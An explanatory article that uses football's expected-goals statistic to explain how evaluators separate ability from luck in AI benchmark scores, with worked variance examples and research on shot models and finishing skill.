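# Expected goals and luck adjustment in AI evaluations

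## What counts as luck in a single test result

Expected goals, or xG, is a football statistic that gives each shot a probability of becoming a goal. Analysts add up the probabilities of a team's shots to measure the quality of its chances, then compare the sum with the goals the team scored. The difference reflects some mixture of finishing skill and luck. Researchers who test artificial intelligence have a similar problem when they give a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and count how many it gets right. That count reflects both the model's ability and luck in that particular test, and several statistical methods exist for separating the two.

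When a football team wins with few good chances, or a language model tops a benchmark after one run, it is unclear how much of the result would happen again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) write in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by acting in an environment) report a score from one run per task, assuming that one run is reliable enough.

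### Items, runs and success probabilities

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. In a red-team test, where testers attack a model to make it misbehave, an item is one attack prompt. In a run, a model attempts each item in a test once, under fixed settings.

In its guidance *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to record a long list of settings: the model version, the company serving the model, the prompt templates, the scoring rules and the "inference settings", which control how the model generates its output. One inference setting, temperature, controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. Because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, two runs under identical settings can give different answers to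 the same item. The network warns that setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all of this variation, because outputs still vary for reasons other than sampling, such as how a provider batches requests.

Each item has a success probability, which is the chance that a given model passes it on a fresh attempt. A run shows only a pass or a fail. A model's capability is its mean success probability over a stated population of items, under stated settings. The benchmark score is an estimate of that mean, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two.

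Nobody can observe a success probability directly, a difficulty that educational testing has faced for decades. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) explains that a test taker's "true score" is the average score the person would get over repetitions of the measurement. Testers define this average rather than observe it, and it is not a deep fact about what the person really knows. With people, the repetitions are mostly imaginary because, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out, humans cannot completely forget their previous thoughts. A language model can start again from the same blank state as often as the tester's budget allows, so testers could actually run the repetitions.

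### Luck relative to what?

A true score is an average over repetitions, so its value depends on what counts as a repetition. Lee and Harris state outright that no definition of a repetition is universally correct. The tester decides which conditions may change between repetitions. Variation from those conditions counts as measurement error, and everything the tester holds constant is part of what is being measured.

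We can't say how much of a score was luck until we specify what the score is supposed to estimate. For a benchmark, there are two obvious candidates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the exact items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to them.

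If the score is meant to measure performance on these exact items, the only luck is run-to-run noise, which is variation in the score from the model giving different answers to the same items. If it is meant to measure performance on all items like them, there is also item-sampling noise, which comes from which items were chosen for the test. Wang calls these prediction noise and data noise. The football result has the same ambiguity. One can ask how often the team would win if the players took the same shots again, or if the two teams played a new match with new shots.

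In an example from Wang, model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52, and both would give the same answers if asked again. B's two-point lead on those 100 questions therefore involves no luck. But if the questions are a sample from a large pool on which each model would get about half right, the choice of questions alone gives each model's number of correct answers a standard deviation of 5. The two-point lead is then weak evidence that B is better on the whole pool.

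Wang thinks an evaluator should target the exact items only in special cases, such as a driving test whose questions are all public, or a few important open problems that people want solved. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, considers them the proper target in more cases. These include reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems and auditing a bank of test items, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems. He grants that broader questions, such as whether a training method narrows what a model can solve, are usually about the population of problems.

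The two agree about the mathematics but disagree about what people want from a benchmark, and Wang seems closer to how people ordinarily use one. Someone choosing a model for their own work does not care about those particular 100 questions. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the Keller report, leaves the choice to evaluators, who need only state it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) supposes that a benchmark's questions are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. People write and select real benchmark questions, so a random draw is at best an approximation of that process. An error bar for "all items like these" is therefore only as reliable as the claim that the items are typical of some larger population.

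A result can vary with more than the choice of items. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a hypothetical colleague who re-runs a comparison of ten models and gets a different ranking after small changes in the prompt template, the random seed and the people scoring the answers. With the settings fixed, only the new random seed counts as luck; a new prompt template measures the model under different conditions. But someone who wants to know how the model does across all reasonable prompts would be right to call the choice of template luck too.

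Some errors are not luck under any of these definitions. For example, a model that saw the test questions during training will score higher on them than on similar questions it has not seen. This happens on every run, so averaging over runs will not reveal the error.

### The law of total variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. By the law of total variance, the two kinds of noise add, so the total variance of a test result equals the average variance within an item plus the variance between the items' success probabilities.

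Write $s$ for the result on a randomly drawn item (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and $p$ for the model's success probability on that item. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{E}[p(1-p)] + \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

where E means the average over the population of items. The term $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single pass or fail. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, where the outcome is a coin toss, and it is zero when the model always passes or always fails. Averaged over items, it gives the run-to-run part. $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is the item-sampling part.

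To prove this, let $\mu$ be the average of $p$. A random item yields a pass with probability $\mu$, so the total variance is $\mu - \mu^2$. Subtracting and adding the average of $p^2$ splits this into $(\mu - \operatorname{E}[p^2])$, the run-to-run part, and $(\operatorname{E}[p^2] - \mu^2)$, the item-sampling part. For the number of passes on a test of $n$ items, all three variances are $n$ times as large, provided that the items are independent draws and the result on one does not affect the result on another.

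Suppose a model takes a 100-item test and has a success probability of 0.9 on each of 50 easy items and 0.3 on each of 50 hard ones. Its expected score is 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.3 = 60.

A model's score varies between runs even when the items stay the same. Each easy item contributes a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and each hard item 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With 50 of each, the total variance is 4.5 + 10.5 = 15, so the score has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, and about three runs in four will land between 56 and 64. If two models had these same success probabilities on every item and each took the test once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and one would probably score higher than the other.

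Next, let the items change too. Suppose the 100 items are a random draw from a large pool that is half easy and half hard. A fresh draw will rarely contain exactly 50 easy items; the number of easy ones has a standard deviation of 5. Each easy item that takes the place of a hard one raises the expected score by 0.6. So the luck of the draw moves the expected score by 5 × 0.6 = 3 points, a variance of 9. The total variance is 15 + 9 = 24, and the standard deviation is 4.9 points. (Variances add and standard deviations don't, which is why 3.9 and 3 make 4.9 here.)

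Suppose the model scores 66, six points above expectation. A score at least that high turns up in about 8% of runs if the question is about these exact items, and in about 13% of tests if it is about the whole pool.

The total of 24 does not depend on how the success probabilities spread out, as long as their average in the pool is 0.6. Only the split changes:

| Success probabilities in the pool | Run-to-run variance | Item-sampling variance | Total |
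|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every item | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 0.9 on half the items, 0.3 on the other half | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| 1 on 60% of items, 0 on the other 40% | 0 | 24 | 24 |

These rows look the same in a single run, because each item shows only one pass or one fail. The usual formula for the standard error of a pass-or-fail score, which Miller gives as $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$ with $\bar{s}$ for the share of passes, yields 4.9 percentage points for any score of 60 out of 100. That figure is correct for estimating the score on the pool the items were drawn from. As a standard error for the score on these exact items, it is correct in the top row, too large in the middle row and far too large in the bottom row, where the score would never change between runs. Ye uses a case similar to the bottom row, with half the problems at probability 0 and half at 1, to show how a method built for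 freshly drawn items overstates the uncertainty in a fixed-test score, which in this case is zero.

### Putting the probability in place of the outcome

Miller writes the score on item $i$ as $s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the expected score and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random part that averages zero. For a pass-or-fail item, $x_i$ is the probability of passing. All the run-to-run noise is in $\varepsilon_i$, so replacing the observed score with $x_i$ removes it.

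In the 100-item test, every easy item now counts 0.9 and every hard item 0.3, whether or not the model passed it this time. The score is therefore 60 on every run, and the run-to-run variance of 15 disappears. For someone interested in the whole pool, the standard deviation falls from 4.9 points to 3. The remaining 3 points come from the choice of items, so even perfect knowledge of the success probabilities on these items would not reduce them.

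If a multiple-choice prompt makes the model give its answer in its first token (a word or piece of a word), Miller recommends using the probability that the model assigned to the correct option as the score.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to reduce noise. If the 100 items are true/false questions with one-token answers, the model at temperature zero always gives its more probable answer, so a success probability of 0.9 becomes 1 and a success probability of 0.3 becomes 0. Apart from small variations that persist at temperature zero, the score is then the same on every run, but it is 50 instead of 60, and the item-sampling variance rises from 9 to 25. The score therefore describes the model under a different setting and is a noisier estimate of performance on the whole question pool.

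The replacement is also only as accurate as the probabilities used. If an evaluator mistakenly gave the hard items a success probability of 0.4, the adjusted score would be 65 on every run, and nobody would notice the five-point error from the scores alone.

For most tests, someone has to estimate the probability of success. Nobody can repeat a shot under the same conditions, so an xG model estimates the probability from records of many similar shots. An AI evaluator can often run the same AI model on the same item repeatedly and count the passes. When repeated runs are too expensive, the evaluator can estimate the probability from the item's difficulty or from how far a failed attempt got, but must then trust a model of the task, much as a football analyst trusts a model of the shot.

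## How an expected-goals model values a shot

An xG model is trained on a long list of past shots, each labeled as a goal or not. Only about one shot in ten goes in, so a short list would contain too few goals to learn from. *A Goal Scoring Probability Model for Shots* (Anzer and Bauer, 2021) used 105,627 shots from the top two German divisions between 2013 and 2020.

Each shot also comes with features, the facts about it that the model may use. The usual ones are the distance to the goal, the angle between the posts as seen from the ball, and whether the player used a foot or the head. People watching the match log these by hand. Richer models also use tracking data from cameras that record the position of every player and the ball up to 25 times a second. Tracking data let Anzer and Bauer include the number of defenders between the ball and the goal, the goalkeeper's position, and the pressure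 on the shooter. They show two shots from roughly the same spot. In one, a defender and the goalkeeper are well placed to stop the ball, and in the other, the attacker has dribbled past everyone and faces an empty goal. A model that uses only distance and angle gives both shots the same value.

The hand-logged shot times do not line up with the tracking data. In a sample of 219 shots, they were off by 1.8 seconds on average, and two seconds after a goal the scorer may already be celebrating. Anzer and Bauer therefore had to write an algorithm to find the moment of each shot in the tracking data before they could fit a model.

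### From features to a probability

The simplest common method is logistic regression. Write $p$ for the probability of a goal and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the features. Then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_m x_m$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of scoring. Its logarithm can be any number, positive or negative, while $p$ stays between 0 and 1. Here is a small model with made-up coefficients, for illustration only:

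$$z = -1.3 - 0.1\,d + 0.03\,a - 0.9\,h, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres, $a$ is the angle between the posts in degrees, and $h$ is 1 for a header and 0 otherwise. Take a kick from 11 metres, straight in front of goal, where the posts are 37 degrees apart. It has $z = -1.3 - 1.1 + 1.11 = -1.29$, which gives a probability of 0.22. A header from the same place gets 0.10. A kick from 25 metres, where the posts are only 17 degrees apart, gets 0.04.

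In a real model, a computer searches for the coefficients with the lowest log loss on past shots. The log loss of one shot is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so it is highest for confident predictions that turn out wrong. A shot with an xG of 0.2 has a log loss of 1.61 if it goes in and 0.22 if it doesn't.

This logistic model assumes that each extra metre lowers the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the goalkeeper is doing. Many recent models instead use boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that split shots by questions such as whether the ball is within 12 metres or the goalkeeper is in the way. Each tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. *Beyond Expected Goals* (Pipping-Gamón, Feng and Sabin, 2025) compared the methods on English Premier League shots not used to train the models. Logistic regression had an average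 log loss of 0.356 with distance alone and 0.337 with all the features, while boosted trees reached 0.326.

### Where the idea came from

The method is older than the term "expected goals". *The path to a goal* (2025) traces it to Richard Pollard and Charles Reep, who fitted a logistic regression to football shots in 1997 and found that location and angle mattered most. *Expected goals in football* (Mead, O'Hare and McMenemy, 2023) reports that most writers credit the term to Brian Macdonald's 2012 paper on ice hockey, and some to Sam Green's football article from the same year.

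Macdonald's "expected goals", as he describes it on the hockey site Arctic Ice Hockey, was a regression that predicted a team's scoring rate in even-numbered games from its total goals, shots, hits and faceoffs in odd-numbered ones. It gave no probability to any single shot. Its correlation with later scoring was 0.55, against about 0.37 for the usual counts of shot attempts. The hockey work closest to modern xG is *Evaluating NHL Goalies, Skaters, and Teams Using Weighted Shots* (Macdonald, Lennon and Sturdivant, 2012), which fitted a logistic regression to individual shots and called the result "weighted shots".

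### Checking the probabilities

A model is calibrated if shots it gives a 20% chance of scoring go in about 20% of the time. One shot can't show this, so analysts check shots in groups. In *One xG model to rule them all?*, Bajons and Harringer tested the model of Hudl-StatsBomb, a large commercial supplier of football data, on 88,737 shots from ten leagues, excluding penalties. They sorted the shots by xG, split them into twenty equal groups, and compared each group's average xG with the share of its shots that were scored. Most groups had a low xG, and in those the two figures nearly matched. For xG between 0.1 and 0.3, players scored more often than the model predicted.

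A model can be calibrated without separating good chances from bad ones. A model that gave every shot 0.096, the overall share of shots scored in this data, would be calibrated, but its log loss would be 0.3162. The Hudl-StatsBomb model's log loss is lower, at 0.2535, so its values do separate good chances from bad ones.

Small errors can still add up. The averages in Bajons and Harringer's paper imply that players scored about 235 more goals than the summed xG of roughly 8,300. If every xG value were right, the number of goals would have a standard deviation of less than 90, so luck is a poor explanation for the surplus. The surplus also varied with the type of shot and the score. Shots with a player's stronger foot produced an average of 0.009 more goals than their xG, shots with the weaker foot 0.011 fewer, and rebounds 0.010 more. Teams in the lead scored more than the model expected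 and trailing teams scored less, although this may partly reflect that better teams are in the lead more often.

Bajons and Harringer then built their own boosted-tree model with these features added. Its log loss was slightly lower, at 0.2523, and its total agreed with the goals scored. The agreement on the total is less impressive because they trained the model on other shots from the same leagues and seasons, which made it likely to get the overall scoring rate right. When they trained on only one league's data, the Hudl-StatsBomb model generally did better than theirs.

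Comparing total predicted goals with total goals scored is a weak test of a model, because errors on individual shots can cancel out. Chance also affects the totals. Anzer and Bauer's model predicted 151.6 goals from 1,357 new shots, and players scored 150. Even a perfect model would typically miss by about ten goals on that many shots, so the close match is partly luck.

### From shot values to a scoreline

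In symbols, as in *Leicester's Tale* (2026), a team's xG for a match is

$$\text{xG} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

for $N$ shots. The sum is an average over many imaginary repetitions, and by itself it does not give the chance of scoring no goals, or three. If the shots are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of another, the number of goals follows a Poisson binomial distribution. This is the distribution of the number of successes in a series of trials with different probabilities.

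Brandes, in *Calculating match outcomes*, computes it one shot at a time. A team can have $k$ goals after shot $i$ in two ways: it had $k-1$ and scored, or it had $k$ and missed. So

$$P_i(k) = p_i\,P_{i-1}(k-1) + (1-p_i)\,P_{i-1}(k)$$

Suppose a team takes the three shots from the small model above, worth 0.22, 0.10 and 0.04. After the first shot, it has no goals with probability 0.78 and one with probability 0.22. After the second, the chance of exactly one goal is 0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 0.22 = 0.276. After the third, the team has no goals with probability 0.674, one with 0.293, two with 0.032 and three with 0.001. The average number of goals is 0.36, the sum of the three shot values.

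Two teams can have the same xG and different chances of winning. In an example from Brandes, team P has a single shot worth 0.8, about the value of a penalty, and team N has eight shots worth 0.1 each. Both have an xG of 0.8. N fails to score with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, so P wins 1–0 with probability 0.8 × 0.43, or 34%. The match is a draw 39% of the time, and N wins the remaining 26%. N wins less often because its average includes some matches in which it scores more goals than it needs to win, whereas P never scores more than once. In a second example from Brandes, N has nine shots of mixed quality that add up to 0.9, and P is still very slightly more likely to win.

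Anzer and Bauer found that the side with more xG won 73.3% of real matches that had a winner, while the side with more shots won only 56.2%.

### Two shots in one attack

Independence fails most plainly with rebounds. Suppose a player takes a shot worth 0.5, the goalkeeper saves it, and a teammate shoots from the rebound with a probability of 0.6. The sum is 1.1 expected goals from an attack that can produce at most one. The second shot happens only after a miss, so the chance of a goal is

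$$p_1 + (1-p_1)\,p_2 = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$$

Anzer and Bauer use this formula for any two shots within five seconds. A Poisson binomial, which treats the shots as independent, would give this attack a 30% chance of producing two goals.

The figure of 0.8 assumes that every miss leads to the second shot. danny.page's *Exploring Variance in Expected Goals* applies the same reasoning to a three-shot attack, but according to a later note there, the true chance is lower because many misses bring no rebound. If only half of misses led to a second shot, the attack above would be worth 0.65 at the moment of the first shot.

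Pipping-Gamón and colleagues describe an attack by Orlando City in February 2025 with four shots in four seconds, worth 0.05, 0.52, 0.68 and 0.38 xG. These sum to 1.63, while the formula for the probability of at least one goal gives 0.91. Soccermatics' *Introducing expected goals* describes a match that Bayern Munich won 1–0 against Lyon with an xG of 0.45 to Lyon's 1.68. But 0.7 of Lyon's total came from a shot and its rebound in the same minute, which weakens the case that they deserved better.

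Adding up the xG of every shot still gives the right number of goals in the long run. Suppose 100 attacks each begin with a shot worth 0.5, and every miss brings a rebound worth 0.6. On average, the first shots yield 50 goals and the 50 rebounds yield 30 more, for a total of 80, which equals the summed xG of 100 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.6. In a single match the sum misleads, because an attack that scores with its first shot adds only 0.5 while one that misses its first shot adds 1.1.

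The at-least-one formula undercounts goals if an analyst applies it only to the shots that took place. The 50 quick goals then count 0.5 each and the other 50 attacks count 0.8 each, for a total of 65, which is 15 too few.

### Counting possessions instead of shots

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used tracking data from three Premier League seasons to study whether correcting for rebounds improves predictions. They also wanted to credit dangerous moments that never become shots. In their example, Real Madrid's Rodrygo shoots from 35 yards, a chance worth about 0.03 xG. Moments later, a cross almost reaches a teammate right in front of goal, but a defender gets to the ball first. Because the cross doesn't lead to a shot, it adds nothing to the team's xG.

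Their measure, xG+, multiplies two probabilities at each moment: that a shot will occur within the next second, and that such a shot would go in. They combined the values within a possession, either with the at-least-one formula or by taking the single largest value, and added up the possessions of a match. From each measure they estimated every team's attacking and defensive strength, and used these strengths to predict goals. They left out one of the 114 matchdays at a time, fitted the models to the other 113, and predicted the missing one. The mean squared errors were:

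| How the values were combined | xG | Shot probability alone | xG+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all shots | 2.90 | – | – |
| At least one goal per possession | 2.94 | 2.90 | 2.84 |
| Largest value per possession | 2.91 | 2.87 | 2.84 |

Limiting each possession to one goal made ordinary xG slightly worse. The improvement of about 2% came from counting the near-shots. With the at-least-one formula, xG+ beat the plain sum on 69 of the 114 matchdays, which would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time if the two were equally good.

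A second test gave the opposite result on rebounds. The researchers set aside a fifth of the matchdays and refitted everything on ten random selections from the rest. Per-possession xG beat the plain sum in all ten refits and had the largest gains of any measure. But all ten refits predicted the same matches, so they are closer to one result from about 23 matchdays than to ten separate results. Overall, the evidence is fairly good for xG+ but inconclusive on rebounds alone.

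Anzer and Bauer doubt that chances without a shot matter much, because the official Bundesliga data records an average of only 0.93 per match. But that count depends on what the person logging the match considers a chance, and xG+ also picks up many smaller threats.

### What xG removes from a result

*Evaluating Sports Analytics Models* (Davis, Bransen and colleagues, 2022) describes an xG value as the chance that a typical player would score from the shot. According to the paper, xG is meant to separate the ability to reach good positions from the randomness of converting them. Along with that randomness, it removes everything else between the shot and the net, including the skill of the shooter and the goalkeeper.

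When Liverpool won 2–1 at Tottenham in November 2022, the xG was 1.18 to 1.21. The Conversation reports that Tottenham's manager called his team unlucky, while Liverpool's manager pointed to the quality of Mohamed Salah, who had scored twice from three shots with a combined xG of 0.67. The xG figures fit both explanations. Analysts call the number of goals scored minus total xG "goals above expectation" (GAX).

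An analyst could add team strength to the model, as Bajons and Harringer did, which improved their predictions of match results. But the expected goals then already include a strong attack's finishing skill, so that skill no longer shows up as goals above expectation. The model builder's choice of inputs therefore affects what will later look like luck, just as the definition of a repetition does in a test.

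Some luck also remains in a match's xG, because it depends on which chances happened to arise. If a cross is an inch too long, for example, there may be no shot to count. A benchmark score has similar noise from the sampling of its items.

### Does it predict later goals?

Ignoring finishing skill would do more harm than good if teams differed a lot in it. Heuer and Rubner (2012), in *Towards the perfect prediction of soccer matches*, examined this in the German Bundesliga from 1995 to 2011. They did not have xG, so they used a sports magazine's plain counts of scoring chances. Teams converted between about 15% and 35% of their chances over a season, but most of that variation was noise. After the random part is removed, the remaining variance corresponds to a standard deviation of only 1.3 percentage points between teams.

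Chances predicted later goals better than goals did. A team's goal difference in the first half of the season had a correlation of 0.56 with its goal difference in the second half, while its first-half difference in chances had a correlation of 0.65. Even perfect knowledge of each team's strength would have given a correlation of only 0.73, because luck also affects results in the second half. Ten matches of chances predicted later goal difference about as well as 21 matches of goals.

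Studies mostly agree that xG helps predict a team's future results. Anzer and Bauer found that past xG predicted a team's goal difference over the rest of the season better than traditional measures, especially between the tenth and twentieth matchdays. In 2015, the blogger Sander Ijtsma found that a team's share of xG was the best predictor of its future results, and American Soccer Analysis' *The Replication Project* later found the same.

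Expected goals sometimes predict a team's future scoring only slightly better than past goals do. Mead and colleagues correlated statistics from six matches with a team's average goals in the next six. The correlation was 0.47 for goals and 0.502 for StatsBomb's xG. Their own xG model reached 0.574, but it includes players' market values and team strength ratings, so shot quality alone does not explain the higher correlation.

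Soccermatics' *History and application of xG* advises against reading much into xG from one or two matches, when it is still very random and little more informative than the score. Over several years, goals may be enough. The Conversation's article, written after the 2022 men's World Cup, argued that no xG model had yet been shown to beat the Dixon–Coles model of 1997, which rates teams from goals alone and allows for the strength of their opponents. But Dixon and Coles needed three years of results, and a team can change most of its players in that time. The case for xG is strongest after ten or twenty matches, when there are many shots to count but still few goals.

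## Telling finishing skill from finishing luck

Leaving finishing skill out of xG does little harm when the aim is to predict a team's results, but a club that wants to buy a striker cares about exactly that skill. The usual measure of it is goals above expectation (GAX). For a player who took $N$ shots, it is

$$\text{GAX} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (G_i - \text{xG}_i)$$

where $G_i$ is 1 if shot $i$ went in and 0 if it didn't.

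A player with a GAX of +5 has scored five more goals than the model predicted, but he may still be an ordinary finisher. Write $p_i$ for his true probability of scoring from shot $i$, and $q_i$ for the probability that an average player would have had. Then

$$G_i - \text{xG}_i = (G_i - p_i) + (p_i - q_i) + (q_i - \text{xG}_i)$$

The term $(G_i - p_i)$ is luck, $(p_i - q_i)$ is skill, and $(q_i - \text{xG}_i)$ is the error of the xG model. Luck tends to cancel out over many shots, but model error may not. If the model undervalues the kind of chance a player usually gets, that error adds a little to his GAX every time he shoots from one.

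### How many shots it takes

Davis and Robberechts (2024), in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability*, assume that finishing skill exists and ask why GAX detects it so poorly. One reason is that most players take too few shots. In Europe's five biggest leagues, only 9% of players who shoot at all take more than 50 shots in a season, and those players score from about 11% of their shots.

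To see how much this matters, Davis and Robberechts simulated players whose skill they knew. They first trained an xG model, a logistic regression on location, distance, angle and body part, on 43,110 open-play shots from the 2015/16 season. Each simulated player then took shots from locations drawn at random from the real ones. A player with a skill advantage of 25% scored with a probability 1.25 times the xG, so a chance worth 0.10 became worth 0.125 to him. They stopped at 25% because that is roughly how far Lionel Messi exceeded his xG over his career. They repeated each case 10,000 times and recorded the average GAX and its standard deviation:

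| Skill advantage | 25 shots | 50 shots | 100 shots | 150 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 ± 1.39 | −0.02 ± 1.97 | −0.06 ± 2.78 | 0.01 ± 3.43 |
| 5% | 0.12 ± 1.41 | 0.22 ± 2.01 | 0.44 ± 2.83 | 0.75 ± 3.50 |
| 10% | 0.23 ± 1.43 | 0.48 ± 2.03 | 0.93 ± 2.87 | 1.48 ± 3.55 |
| 15% | 0.35 ± 1.46 | 0.72 ± 2.07 | 1.42 ± 2.92 | 2.21 ± 3.61 |
| 25% | 0.60 ± 1.51 | 1.22 ± 2.14 | 2.38 ± 3.00 | 3.70 ± 3.73 |

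After 100 shots, a finisher as good as Messi has scored on average only 2.4 more goals than expected. An ordinary player does at least that well by luck in about one season in five.

Beating xG year after year is better evidence of finishing skill, but even great finishers often fail to do it. A player with a 25% advantage who takes 100 shots a season has a 70.0% chance of beating his xG in at least four seasons out of five. With a 10% advantage and 125 shots a season, the chance is 41.6%. For a player with a 50% chance of beating his xG each season, it is 19%.

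The table also allows a rough estimate of how many shots would be enough. The average GAX grows in proportion to the number of shots $n$, while its standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. For the 25% finisher, the column for 100 shots gives an average of $0.0238n$ and a standard deviation of $0.300\sqrt{n}$. The average is two standard deviations above zero when

$$\sqrt{n} = \frac{2 \times 0.300}{0.0238} \approx 25.2, \qquad n \approx 635$$

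That is more than six seasons of 100 shots, during which the player's skill may well have changed. Even after that many shots, about half of equally good players would fall short of the two-standard-deviation line, because such a player only reaches it on average. For a finisher with a 10% advantage, the same calculation gives about 3,800 shots, which is more than almost anyone takes in a career.

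A player's probability of beating xG in a season also depends on where he shoots from. When Davis and Robberechts reran the simulation with the shot locations of twelve well-known players, Robert Lewandowski's locations raised that probability by up to 11 percentage points. This follows from how they defined skill, because a 25% advantage adds more goals to good chances than to poor ones.

### Which shots to count

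Adding up all of a player's shots can also hide what he is good at. Over five Premier League seasons, Paul Pogba scored 17 goals from 242 open-play shots with a total xG of 20.85, which makes him look like a below-average finisher. But Davis and Robberechts found that he beat his xG by a statistically significant margin on shots from 25 to 35 yards, although he took too few of them in any single season to show this. They checked his long shots because he was known for scoring them, and the data probably include some of the goals that earned him that reputation, so the result is somewhat weaker than it sounds.

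Deflections inflated Riyad Mahrez's apparent finishing skill. He took 289 shots in the same five seasons and scored 14.61 more goals than expected. Seventeen of those shots (6%) deflected off another player, and without them his surplus falls by more than a third, to 9.03. Only 2.3% of all shots are deflected, and excluding them would change most players' totals much less.

In *Rethinking player evaluation in sports*, Bajons and Kook (2025) say that whether to mix shot types depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. Someone who cares about shots taken with the foot should count only those and accept the wider margin of error. This seems right, and a benchmark's designer makes the same choice when deciding which population of items a score describes.

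### Who is the average player?

GAX is supposed to compare a player's finishing with the average player's, but xG models are trained on shots, and good finishers take more of them. Davis and Robberechts found that at every distance, players who shoot often convert a larger share of their chances than players who shoot rarely. The model's baseline is therefore better than the average player, so GAX understates how far above average good finishers are.

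To test how much the training data can change the result, they added simulated shots by strong finishers and retrained the model. Adding 4,000 shots from a finisher 25% better than average lowered Messi's GAX from 127.6 to 120.8, although his own goals and shots had not changed.

Davis and Robberechts took their remedy, multi-calibration, from research on fairness in AI, which is concerned with models whose probabilities are right overall but wrong for some group of people. Multi-calibration adjusts a model until its predictions match observed frequencies within many groups, including overlapping ones. Davis and Robberechts grouped players by position (defender, midfielder or attacker) and by how often they shoot (low, medium or high), which gave them nine average players to compare someone with. They could also combine the nine, weighting each by its share of players instead of its share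 of shots.

Messi's open-play record in their data is 375 goals from 1,862 shots:

| Compared with | Expected goals | GAX |
|---|---|---|
| Standard xG model | 247.4 | 127.6 |
| Average player, weighted by number of players | 225.0 | 150.0 |
| Average high-volume attacker | 274.3 | 100.7 |

The correction raises Messi's GAX by nearly 18%. Davis and Robberechts write in their abstract that his GAX is 27% higher than that of a typical high-volume attacker, but their results do not support that wording. He scored 37% more goals than such an attacker would be expected to score from the same shots. The 27% matches the difference between his GAX in the standard model and his GAX against high-volume attackers.

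Which of these baselines to use depends on the question. A club replacing a star striker would want to compare candidates with other high-volume attackers, while someone asking how unusual Messi is might prefer the average of all players. The choice matters less for ranking players. Among 63 players who scored at least five goals in the 2015/16 Premier League, recalibration raised the typical surplus but hardly changed the order.

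Bajons and Kook correct for the same bias without defining any groups. Their residualized GAX is a sum over every shot in the data, including those by other players:

$$\text{rGAX} = \sum_j (G_j - \text{xG}_j)(X_j - f_j)$$

Here $X_j$ is 1 if the player took shot $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $f_j$ is the estimated probability that a shot like that would be his. Multiplying it out gives his ordinary GAX minus the surplus goals that players in general scored from the kinds of shots he takes. If the xG model undervalues those shots for everyone, the subtraction removes the error.

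rGAX changed much less than GAX when the xG model was retrained on very different sets of players. It also has a valid confidence interval, which GAX from a machine-learning model lacks. The two measures are almost perfectly correlated, though, so the correction mostly affects the estimated size of a player's surplus and how certain an analyst can be of it.

### Shrinking toward the average

*Measuring Shooting Overperformance in Soccer* (ElHabr, 2023) compares two hypothetical players, one with 6 goals from 2 xG and another with 120 goals from 100 xG. The first player has a higher ratio of goals to xG (3 versus 1.2), but the second player's record is much stronger evidence of skill. Shrinkage accounts for this by moving each player's ratio toward the group average, and moving it further when there is less data.

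Eightyfivepoints' *Exceeding Expected Goals* (2018), a blog post by Laurie Shaw, does this with a method called empirical Bayes. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values before looking at the individual's record, and updates it with that record. In empirical Bayes, the prior comes from the data on all the players. Shaw used a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. If a player's goals follow a Poisson distribution whose average is his true ratio times his xG, the updated estimate of the ratio is

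$$\frac{a + G}{b + \text{xG}}$$

The prior is equivalent to assuming that every player had already scored $a$ goals from $b$ expected goals before his first real shot. If the prior has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then $a = m^2/s^2$ and $b = m/s^2$. Shaw measured a mean of 1.06 and a standard deviation of 0.3 among Premier League players with at least 50 shots over two seasons, which gives $a = 12.48$ and $b = 11.78$.

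Eden Hazard scored 28 goals from 18.4 xG in those seasons, a raw ratio of 1.52. After shrinkage it is

$$\frac{12.48 + 28}{11.78 + 18.4} = 1.34$$

with a standard deviation of 0.21. This was the highest estimate among players with at least 100 shots. Sergio Agüero scored 40 goals, 12 more than Hazard, but his estimate was almost exactly 1, because his chances were worth 40.8.

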